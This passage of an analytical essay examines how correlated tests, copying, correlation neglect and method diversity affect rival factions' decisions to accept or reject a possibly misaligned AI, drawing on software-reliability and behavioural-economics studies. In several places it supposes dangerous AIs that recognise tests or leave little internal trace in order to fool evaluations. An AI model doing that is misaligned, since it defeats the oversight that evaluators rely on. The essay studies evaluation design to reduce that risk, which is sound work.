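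Other kinds of dependence do less damage. Ladha's 1992 paper *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* considers voters who depend on a few dominant schools of thought. According to Dietrich and List, models of this type still let a majority approach certainty, only more slowly, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. In those models the evidence can keep growing with the number of voters, but it cannot when five factions all rely on the same report.

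### The effective number of judgments

When factions produce numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much partly shared judgments are worth. Let each of n factions make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two factions' errors. This is the same ρ as in the earlier models, since the common error is all that two factions' errors have in common. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² from the factions taken singly, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

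σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments, which is the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Five factions | Twenty factions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
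| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the factions' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five factions are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a sixth would add only 0.05. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) works out the theory for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. A set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source can fall very rapidly, as Clemen and Winkler point out.

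The formula assumes that every pair of factions is equally correlated and that every estimate gets equal weight. Suppose four factions copy a single estimate and the fifth has an independent one. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.6, so the formula gives 1.5 independent judgments. But someone who knew about the copying could count the four as one, give the fifth equal weight, and have two. The formula also assumes that each error is zero on average. If every available test tends to overrate AIs, collecting more uncorrelated judgments won't remove that bias.

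Yes-or-no verdicts are a bigger problem, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all five are wrong together. Suppose each test passes a dangerous AI 30% of the time, and any two verdicts have a correlation of 0.2. If the correlation arises because all five factions share a single verdict a fifth of the time and get independent verdicts otherwise, a dangerous AI gets five passes 6.2% of the time. If it arises because some dangerous AIs are harder to catch than others, with difficulty following a beta distribution (a standard choice), the figure is 2.7%. Treating the five verdicts as 2.8 independent ones would give 3.5%, which is wrong in both cases.

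The value of ρ depends on the cases being judged as well as on the tools. Researchers can estimate it by giving several judges the same cases, as they have done with AI judges, but the estimate holds only for similar cases. For example, five tests might make unrelated mistakes about ordinary AIs but all fail on an AI that has learned to recognise tests.

### Knowing what the others know

Suppose two factions could expel a misaligned AI only by acting together. Each would need to know that the AI is misaligned, and that the other knows this and is ready to act. More closely correlated tests might seem to make this coordination easier.

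*Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* (Awaya and Krishna, 2025) shows that they can do the opposite. In its example, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing pays 1 if conditions are good and the other player also invests, and otherwise pays nothing. Each player privately sees two results. Every result is bad when conditions are bad, and each has an 80% chance of being good when conditions are good, so even one good result proves that conditions are good.

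The critical player sees one good result and one bad one, and so knows that conditions are good but has to guess whether the other player knows it too. If the two players' results are independent, there is a 96% chance that the other has at least one good result. If the results are positively correlated, the player's own bad result makes it more likely that the other saw bad results as well, and in the example the probability drops to 94%. At a cost of 0.95, the player would invest in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, a player with two good results also stays out, because the other may have only one, so nobody ever invests. Awaya and Krishna prove that the same thing can happen after any sufficiently long series of results.

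For the factions, a good result would be hard proof that the AI is misaligned. A faction whose shared test found proof on one run and nothing on the next might suspect that its rival had found nothing on either. The effect is small in the example, where it matters only for costs between 0.94 and 0.96. It also depends on the results being private, so it doesn't arise with a published report that everyone knows everyone has read. Awaya and Krishna also cite work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which the more informative of two tests eventually produces more common beliefs, however correlated the results are.

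### Agreement by copying

Factions can also agree without sharing any test, if the later ones follow the earlier ones. Suppose the five decide in turn. Each runs a separate test, with the same pass rates as before, and sees the earlier factions' decisions but not their test results. Each accepts the AI if it puts the chance of danger below 20%, and none cares about beating the others.

The first faction accepts after a pass, which leaves a 12.5% chance of danger, and declines after a fail, which leaves 75%. The others can therefore work out its result from its decision. If the first accepts, the second still follows its own test, because a pass and a fail leave a 50% chance of danger. If the second also accepts, the third still follows its own test, because two passes and a fail leave 25%. But once three factions have accepted, the fourth puts the danger at only 10% even after a fail, so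 it accepts whatever its test result, as does the fifth.

Economists call this an information cascade. Each faction has reasoned correctly, but the five acceptances provide only as much evidence as three tests. The chance of danger is 1.6%, about nine times what it would be after five independent passes. Publishing test results alongside decisions would help. If the fourth faction accepted but disclosed that its test had failed, a fifth faction whose test also failed would estimate a 44% chance of danger and decline.

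Refusals cascade even sooner. If the first faction declines, the second would estimate a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous even if it passed the second faction's own test, so it declines too, as does every faction after it. Copying therefore has much the same effect as sharing a test. When factions see one another's decisions, at least one accepts a dangerous AI 30% of the time, compared with 83% when all five rely only on their own tests. But all five accept it 2.7% of the time instead of 0.24%, and all five reject a trustworthy AI 10% of the time, which almost never happens when they decide separately.

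The factions in this example know that the fourth acceptance tells them nothing. *Correlation Neglect in Games* (Mudekereza, 2025) instead models people who treat every action they observe as independent. They become surer of their estimates than they should be, and the more correlated the actions are, the fewer people choose the objectively better option. Seeing more actions doesn't correct this. In one application, banks that treat one another's failures as unrelated underestimate their own likely losses. The model assumes that people ignore correlation completely, so how far it applies depends on whether real people do.

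### How people weigh repeated evidence

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it by paying people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced a noisy signal of the number. One group received the four signals separately. The other group received the first computer's signal and three averages, each combining that signal with one of the others. People in this group could recover the other three signals by doubling each average and subtracting the first signal.

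In one round, the true number was −23, but the first computer's signal was 810. The other three signals were −822, −99 and 409, so all four averaged 74.5. The group with overlapping signals saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442.25. That group's median answer was 208.5, compared with 75 in the group with separate signals.

Enke and Zimmermann score each person's neglect from 0, for someone who corrects fully for the overlap, to 1, for someone who treats the messages as independent. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. The people with overlapping messages also earned about a fifth less. They didn't improve when the stakes were tripled or over ten rounds. In a market version, with 144 people in each group, the median with overlapping messages was 0.69.

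Enke and Zimmermann sorted the participants statistically into two types. About 17% made almost no mistake, while the other 83% had an average score of about 0.8. The median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, so most people could handle the overlap when it was easy to see. A faction's analysts would have far more time and training than these participants, but the overlap between real evaluations is also much harder to trace than one number averaged into three others.

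*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) studied arguments instead of numbers. The study was partly prompted by Harvey and colleagues, who found that more than 80% of the climate-denying blogs they examined relied on one self-proclaimed polar bear expert. Each of its five experiments had three groups of 80 participants. In the first, one group read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting that it wouldn't. A second group read the same articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

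Four different experts raised confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the third group. One expert cited four times raised it by 13 points, and the two-point gap was not statistically significant. Most participants could identify the experts they had read about, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. The result was similar when students with no expertise wrote the articles, with gains of 12 and 11 points. When participants had to recall the sources before giving their opinion, the gains were 14 and 11.

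In the fourth experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred a single source. When those who had chosen different sources read the articles, their confidence did not rise significantly more with different sources than with one. The increases were 20 and 14 points, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

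The fifth experiment, in which the articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus, had a different result. Confidence rose by 23 points when the articles cited several witnesses, but by only 4 when they all cited the same one. People evidently understand that repeating one eyewitness's story adds little. With an economic forecast, they may assume that several writers chose the same expert because the expert is good. Factions might reason the same way about a test that several laboratories have adopted, and this reasoning would have some merit if each laboratory had first examined the test carefully, though the test would still provide only one verdict.

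Later evidence is mixed. FORRT lists one attempt to replicate *The Illusion of Consensus*, a student project in a 2023 collection by Boyce and colleagues, and classes it as a failure. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few to reveal a difference. They showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either different experts or the same one each time. The two groups were about equally persuaded after the first few posts, but from then on confidence kept rising with new experts and levelled off when the same expert was repeated. The experiment had 132 participants, and a second one with 146 found the same pattern for posts against the crops.

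In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, by Alister and colleagues, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims. Most of them were insensitive to whether a consensus had formed independently. Only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement, according to Connor Desai and colleagues. Most of these results fit the title of another paper, Alister, Perfors and Ransom's *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. People can discount repetition, but many do so only when something draws their attention to it. The stronger claim, that people see no difference at all between one source and several, now looks doubtful. Five factions is also closer in number to the four articles that fooled people than to the ten posts that didn't.

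People can also read too little into what others do, which is how Eyster and Rabin explain the winner's curse. In their example, a seller who knows the condition of a used car offers it to a buyer at a fixed price. The seller will sell at that price only if the car is worthless, but the buyer may take it anyway because they don't ask why it is for sale. A government could make both mistakes about the AI at once, counting four acceptances as four separate tests while reading no bad news into the fifth faction's refusal, and the two errors would reinforce each other.

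### Agreement between enemies

Agreement between rivals looks more convincing than agreement between friends. Allies may defer to one another or go easy on a partner's product, while a rival has a motive to look for faults. If two hostile states both declare an AI safe, collusion is an unlikely explanation. If one of them wanted to discredit the AI, its endorsement is stronger evidence, provided it did its own checking.

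Hostility affects factions' motives but is a poor guide to where their evidence came from. Rivals share evaluation tools because the tools are expensive to build and experts are scarce, and neither reason disappears when relations are bad. Intelligence services, whose job is to be suspicious, have been misled together by a single source. So an outsider who treats rivalry as a sign of independence can misjudge rivals much more badly than allies. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that five allies are passing on the same verdict, but only a 1% chance that five enemies are. After five passes, the earlier table gives a danger of 8.0% for the allies and 0.39% for the enemies. If both groups in fact relied on a single test, the true figure is 12.5% for each. The outsider has underestimated the danger by about a third for the allies and by a factor of 32 for the enemies.

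Rivalry also makes it harder to infer a test result from a faction's decision. A faction that fears being left behind may accept an AI even after it fails the test. If the faction accepts half the AIs that fail, an AI it accepts has a 23% chance of being dangerous, compared with 12.5% for one known to have passed. Acceptance by several rivals in a rush may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than acceptance by the same number of allies who are in no hurry.

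These experiments don't settle whether people trust agreement between enemies too much. Yousif and colleagues and Connor Desai and colleagues used articles, essays and posts from sources with no stated quarrel, and the messages in Enke and Zimmermann's study came from computers. Researchers could easily test the question directly by repeating the first experiment on the Japanese economy but attributing the four optimistic articles to newspapers from opposing political camps, all citing the same expert. If the agreement surprised readers, they might look harder for a common source, or they might equally take the surprise as proof that there wasn't one.

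## When different methods lower risk and when they raise it: the theory of diversity

Factions can reduce shared errors by judging the AI with different methods, but whether this makes anyone safer depends on how they use the results. If each faction acts on its own result, every extra method gives a dangerous AI another chance to be approved. Extra methods help when the factions pool their results into one decision that binds everybody, because each method may catch a danger the others missed.

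If five factions use five different methods with independent errors, each with a 10% false-pass rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, at least one faction accepts a dangerous AI with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, as before. All five refuse a trustworthy AI with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. If they all use the same one of these methods, the two probabilities are that method's error rates, 10% and 20%.

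A majority vote goes wrong when at least three methods err together. There are ten ways for exactly three of the five to err, five ways for four and one way for all five, so a majority passes a dangerous AI with probability

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.0086

or 0.9%. The same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 gives a 5.8% chance of refusing a trustworthy AI. If the pool accepts only when all five methods pass the AI, a dangerous one gets in with probability 0.1^5, or 0.001%. But a single false alarm is then enough to keep a trustworthy AI out, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

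If a shared flaw makes all five methods return the same verdict 30% of the time, the majority's false-pass rate rises to 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.0086, or 3.6%.

| Rule | Accepts a dangerous AI: independent | Accepts a dangerous AI: 30% shared | Refuses a trustworthy AI: independent | Refuses a trustworthy AI: 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each faction acts on its own method | 41% | 32% | 0.03% | 6.0% |
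| All factions use one method | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five methods | 0.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All five methods must pass | 0.001% | 3.0% | 67% | 53% |

The shared flaw does the most damage to the strictest rule, unanimity. That rule looked almost perfectly safe when the methods were independent, but it now accepts nearly as many dangerous AIs as a majority vote does, while still refusing more than half of the trustworthy ones. If dangerous and trustworthy AIs are equally common, unanimity is the better choice only when a wrong acceptance is more than about 72 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which people who fear a takeover may well believe.

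The rules also differ in how good each method has to be. Five independent methods used separately would each need a false-pass rate of about 2% to match one shared method with a rate of 10%. Under a majority vote, each could have a rate as high as 25%, or 20% if the methods share a verdict 30% of the time.

### Why separately built methods fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they started having several teams write the same program, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes and that a vote among the programs' outputs would mask them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures would coincide even if the teams never influenced one another, because some inputs are harder than others.

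Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. For a known input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so θ itself varies at random, and the chance that both fail is the average of θ²:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

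The first term is the value expected under independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

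The gap can be far wider when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs are easy for every program and the rest are hard. One program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 3 times in 100,000, but they do so 370 times in 100,000. Once one has failed, the other fails 64% of the time, because an input that made one program fail is probably a hard one.

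For the factions, the inputs are dangerous AIs, and some are better than others at fooling people. Suppose four in five dangerous AIs fool any given method 2.5% of the time, while the remaining fifth, which can recognise a test, fool it 40% of the time. The average false-pass rate is still 10%, but a majority of five methods now passes a dangerous AI 6.4% of the time instead of 0.9%, even though five teams built the methods without consulting one another. If each faction instead decides using its own method, the overlap in errors lowers the chance that at least one faction accepts a dangerous AI from 41% to 28%.

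A majority vote can even be worse than a single method. If seven dangerous AIs in eight never fool any method and the eighth fools each method 80% of the time, one method errs 10% of the time and a majority of five errs 11.8% of the time. Adding more methods pushes the majority's error rate towards 12.5%, since the majority gets nearly every one of the hard AIs wrong. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this can't happen, on average, if no input defeats more than half of the programs. So before trusting a vote, the factions should ask whether some sort of AI would fool most of their methods.

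Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they used hypothetical values. In one case, five programs under a majority vote failed about a hundred times less often than one program, but they would have failed more than a hundred thousand times less often if their failures had been independent. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs instead of five. Diversity still helped a lot, but multiplying the separate failure rates would have greatly overstated reliability.

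### Methods made different on purpose

The Eckhardt–Lee model leaves differences between teams to chance. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended it to teams that have to work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages. Each way of working, A or B, has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

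P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If A's hard inputs are B's easy ones, the two fail together less often than independent programs would.

A behavioural test and an interpretability method might complement each other if they tend to miss different kinds of dangerous AI. Suppose there are two equally common kinds. One recognises tests, and fools the behavioural test 18% of the time but the interpretability method only 2%. The other leaves little trace in its internal computations, and fools the behavioural test 2% of the time and the interpretability method 18%. Each method wrongly passes 10% of dangerous AIs overall, but only 0.36% pass both. With two separately developed behavioural tests, 1.64% would pass both.

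That is a clear gain if the AI needs both passes. If two factions each act on their own test alone, the mixed pair is slightly worse, because at least one faction accepts the AI 19.6% of the time, against 18.4% with two behavioural tests. A theorem of Littlewood and Miller about spreading methods evenly reverses in the same way. With three equally good methods (A, B and C) and five places to fill, a group that is safe unless all five fail should use AABBC rather than AAABC. The same mathematics, applied to catching dangerous AIs instead of missing them, implies that five factions acting separately would do better with AAABC.

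Majority voting fits neither pattern neatly. Littlewood and colleagues note that three diverse methods under a two-out-of-three vote can do worse than a single method. For example, suppose 15% of dangerous AIs are difficult and come in three equally common kinds, and each method misses every AI of a different two kinds. Each method then has a 10% false-pass rate. But every difficult AI fools exactly two methods, so the vote passes all of them, or 15% of dangerous AIs. If the methods' errors were independent, the vote would pass only 2.8%. Requiring all three methods to pass an AI would let no dangerous AIs through.

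Littlewood and colleagues think that nobody could currently justify assuming negative covariance for a real system, and that it may prove to be a mathematical curiosity. They are more hopeful about deliberate difference in general, because if the system fails only when both teams fail, two teams using different but on average equally good methods never do worse than two teams using the same one.

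It is also hard to say what makes two methods different. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies both models to software that AI systems write, defend and test. Engineering standards treat a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the builder. Ghanem argues that this no longer suffices when both use AI, because two organisations can meet the standard while relying on the same underlying model. Changing the supplier may not help much, as different suppliers' models usually learn from overlapping data. Using a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof or a fixed program that looks for known faults, matters more, though such tools cover only the faults they were built for. Trustworthiness is hard to define precisely enough for a proof or a fixed program to check.

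Ghanem proposes measuring dependence instead of inferring it from the organisation chart. The measure is the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws, divided by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher ratio means that builder and checker tend to fail together. The equivalent for two evaluation methods is how often both pass a dangerous AI, divided by how often both would if they were independent. This ratio is 3.25 in the earlier case where one dangerous AI in five recognises tests, and 0.36 for the complementary pair. Ghanem's central claim is that AI builders, defenders and testers drawn from the same source all fail together. This is still a hypothesis, although experiments with separately built software and AI judges have tested parts of it.

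### Two legs under one safety claim

A single faction can also combine methods. Suppose each of the five factions uses two methods of its own and accepts an AI only if it passes both, and all ten methods are independent. Each faction then wrongly accepts a dangerous AI 1% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 4.9% of the time. All five refuse a trustworthy AI only 0.6% of the time. With one shared method, the equivalent rates are 10% and 20%, so the factions reduce both kinds of error without having to agree with each other. The difficulty is finding ten methods that are close to independent.

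Safety engineers call this sort of case a two-legged argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used one for the software that shuts the reactor down. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes each leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim. For example, a behavioural test supports the claim that an AI is safe if we assume that the AI behaves in use as it did in the test. More testing strengthens the evidence but doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

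In their worked example, a leg whose assumptions hold still leaves a 10% chance that the claim is false, and there is a 10% chance that the assumptions don't hold, in which case Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false. One leg therefore leaves a doubt of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and so gives 81% confidence. What a second leg adds depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions fail:

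doubt = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

Confidence rises to 89.1% if r is 1%, as independence would imply, but only to 85.5% if r is 5%. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. This would happen with two different tests of an AI that recognises both.

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are ever quite independent, because finding one false suggests that people don't understand the system very well. They also recall a study of physical constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists worldwide had been overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century. These doubts are hard to quantify, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a new method for doing so in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

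Adding a second leg to a safety argument can also lower confidence, even when that leg's result is favourable. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument with one leg based on testing and another on a formal proof that the software meets its specification. Both legs depend on unobservable assumptions. The proof gives little assurance if the specification is wrong, and the testing gives little if engineers misjudge which results count as failures. These doubts are linked because a team that misunderstood the requirements may have made both mistakes.

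Under one plausible set of beliefs, each leg alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. Under another, successful testing alone gave 99.96% confidence and a successful proof alone gave 96.59%, but both together gave 96.71%. The successful proof therefore made an assessor who had already seen the tests less confident.

This happens because the proof's success is a sign that the specification may be wrong. The assessor in this example thinks that fewer than 1% of systems are flawless, and that a proof against a correct specification would almost always expose a flaw. In the model, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. Success therefore raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. Similarly, an evaluator whose audit finds nothing odd in a very complicated AI might suspect that the audit doesn't work, though the AI could also be exceptionally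 good.

In a third set of beliefs, adding successful tests to a successful proof raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%, although the tests alone raised it from 59% to 71%. Littlewood and Wright searched for such cases by computer. They admit that some of the beliefs in the example where confidence fell seem unlikely for real experts, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Their model does show that two favourable reports are not necessarily better than one.

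### What variety costs

Splitting effort among five methods leaves less for each. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For once in 10,000, they must see 46,000. If five factions split those 46,000 trials equally between separate tests, each test could support a claim of only about one failure in 2,000 demands. The variety may be worth that loss if the results are combined by majority vote. Using the tests separately would be the worst combination, because there would be more tests and each would be weaker.

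Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour safety techniques whose failures differ from the rest over more reliable ones whose failures coincide. For example, a pool might already have a method that wrongly passes 10% of dangerous AIs and need a second. One candidate is a near-copy that also passes 10%, including nine in ten of those the first passes. The other passes 30%, but its failures are independent of the first's. If an AI must pass both methods, the chance of accepting a dangerous one is 9% with the near-copy and 3% with the weaker method. If two factions each use one of the methods and act separately, the chance that at least one faction accepts a dangerous AI is 11% with the near-copy and 37% with the weaker method. Even in the pool, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a different method can be so unreliable that using the good one twice would have been better.

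Keeping methods different also has a drawback. Airbus used deliberately different software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separate teams would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, factions that hide their methods from one another avoid copying each other's errors but lose the chance to have a rival point out their own.

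Improving the methods can also make them less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If all five factions refined their methods on the same collection of known misaligned AIs, the methods would get better at catching AIs of those kinds, but their remaining errors might be much the same.

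### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A faction that wants the AI's help, or a developer that wants to sell it, has a reason to look for an evaluator who will approve it. If there are three independent evaluators, each with a 10% false-pass rate, the probability that at least one will pass a dangerous AI is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. If each of the five factions has three evaluators of its own, the probability that at least one faction will be able to get a dangerous AI passed is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%.

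Economists have studied the same behaviour in credit ratings. In a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, the seller of a financial asset can obtain several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Each agency's estimate is unbiased, but the published ratings are too high. Sellers of simple assets gain little by shopping around because the agencies largely agree, but ratings of complex assets vary enough to make it worthwhile. A large AI is surely closer to a complex asset than a simple one. More competition between agencies also makes the bias worse.

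Pooling works because the methods disagree, and shopping works for the same reason. If the three evaluators give a single shared verdict 30% of the time, the 27% figure falls to 22%, and if they always agree it falls to 10%. When people know that shopping is common, they also have less reason to trust an honest pass. If dangerous and trustworthy AIs are equally common, an AI that passes an evaluator chosen in advance has an 11% chance of being dangerous, compared with 21% if the pass is the best of three verdicts.

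The remedy is to make a faction name its evaluators before any of them starts work and publish every verdict. The verdicts of three evaluators can then be pooled, so having several evaluators protects people. This requirement is easy to impose on a company that needs a regulator's permission, but much harder to impose on a state.

### What would make rivals accept a pooled verdict

When rivals' methods are independent, they lose little by binding themselves. Each gives up the chance to have the AI to itself, but a faction that accepts alone has probably made a mistake. Suppose each faction acts on its own method, and the AI is as likely to be dangerous as trustworthy. The probability that a given faction is the only one to accept is 0.8 × 0.2^4, or 0.13%, if the AI is trustworthy, and 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 6.6%, if it is dangerous. A faction that finds itself alone with the AI should therefore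 be 98% sure that the AI is dangerous.

The pool is also more likely to give each faction a good AI. A faction acting alone accepts a trustworthy AI 80% of the time, whereas a majority vote gives it to everyone 94% of the time and lowers the risk posed by a dangerous AI from 41% to 0.9%. So a faction that cares about its own benefit and safety should want to join. A faction that cares mainly about being ahead of the others may not, because the pool gives everyone the AI at once.

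Obeying a pool's unwelcome verdict is harder than joining the pool. If a faction's own method passed the AI but its pool voted no, the faction should put the chance of danger at 81%, provided it believes the other verdicts. Accepting the AI is then worthwhile only if the faction would gain more than 4.4 times as much from a trustworthy AI as it would lose from a dangerous one. If it had seen only its own pass, a gain of one eighth of the loss would have been enough. Good evidence from rivals therefore reduces the need for enforcement.

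Using different methods can't remove all the risk. As in the deployment race that Tan described, a faction that expects a rival to go ahead anyway has little reason to hold back. Each faction needs a way to notice quickly when another has let the AI in, and reason to believe the others are watching too.

Publishing results while keeping the tests secret is in one respect the easiest arrangement for rivals to accept, because nobody gives up control of anything. Secrecy also stops a developer from training the AI to pass. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing data and reasoning as a first defence against the curse, but warn that disclosure can be dangerous and that people often still disagree after seeing all the same facts. But others have to take a bare result on trust. A faction could falsely announce that an AI had failed, to frighten its rivals away, and then accept the AI itself. Rivals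 could check whether a secret test works by submitting AIs with flaws they had planted, but that wouldn't show whether the faction reported honestly on the AI in question. Having every faction submit a sealed verdict before seeing the others' would help, because none could then copy a rival or adjust its answer.

A mutual veto requires the least trust in other factions' judgement. A faction that fears a reckless rival can block the AI whatever that rival says, provided the AI can't run without everyone's consent, for instance because each faction holds one of five keys to the computers. Even this severe rule is better for a faction than separate use if a dangerous AI would harm it more than about 1.2 times as much as a trustworthy one would benefit it. But vetoes are easy to abuse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Soviet Union, which repeatedly blocked applications for United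 Nations membership in the Security Council's early years. If each faction vetoed one AI in ten out of spite, on top of its honest false alarms, the group would refuse 81% of trustworthy AIs.

A majority vote copes better with one dishonest member. If one of the five always votes to accept, the pool lets in a dangerous AI 5.2% of the time. If one always votes to refuse, the pool turns away a trustworthy AI 18% of the time. In either case, the pool makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single shared test that everyone runs honestly. Two dishonest members voting the same way would remove this advantage, so the rule suits factions that are all rivals of one another better than it suits two hostile blocs.

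Joint panels, in which evaluators from every faction test the AI together, make lying about results much harder because the other factions are in the room. They require more trust in another way, since each faction has to show its methods to its opponents. People who work side by side also tend to settle on one view of the evidence, and a panel that ends up running one agreed test has a 10% false-pass rate however many factions take part. To keep the advantage of a vote, each faction would have to bring its own method and record its verdict before the discussion starts.

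## Experiments with separately built software and AI judges

Researchers have measured how often separately built systems make errors on the same cases. Older experiments compared programs that different people wrote to do the same job, and newer ones compare language models that answer the same questions or grade the same answers. Language models already grade tests, supply training feedback and monitor other models. If five factions tested an AI with five different models as graders, they would be relying on those models to make different mistakes.

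### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

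Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from the output of a heavily tested reference program.

Taken singly, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures were independent, the chance that no program fails on a given case would be

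P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

where p1 to p27 are the programs' own failure rates. Subtracting from 1 both P0 and the chance that exactly one program fails leaves the chance that two or more fail, which comes to about 127 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255. In two of those cases, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

Overlap on this scale would harm a vote far more than it would help people who act separately. By the published counts, at least one program failed on 16,461 cases, only 13% fewer than if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that votes among three programs failed 0.004% of the time on average. That is about 18 times better than a single program, but it would have been more than 600 times better if the same programs had failed independently.

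About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. A shared university didn't explain the overlap either, since every common fault they had found involved programs from both universities.

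The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' work too casual, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They said their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

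Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent, and that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the failures of a program by someone with more than ten years' professional experience coincided with those of a program by a student with none. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs is more persuasive than either point. Its programmers had used methods close to those the critics favoured, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis. The study also rejected the assumption that failures were independent. Knight and Leveson argued only that engineers shouldn't calculate the benefits of voting as if failures were independent, not that voting was useless.

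### The same job for AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They had each of 23 models write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the screening. Across a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity in the same document caused none of the students' common faults.

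Using different programming languages barely helped. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) counts 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. In at least 416 of the 429 cases, therefore, two or more programs failed in each language.

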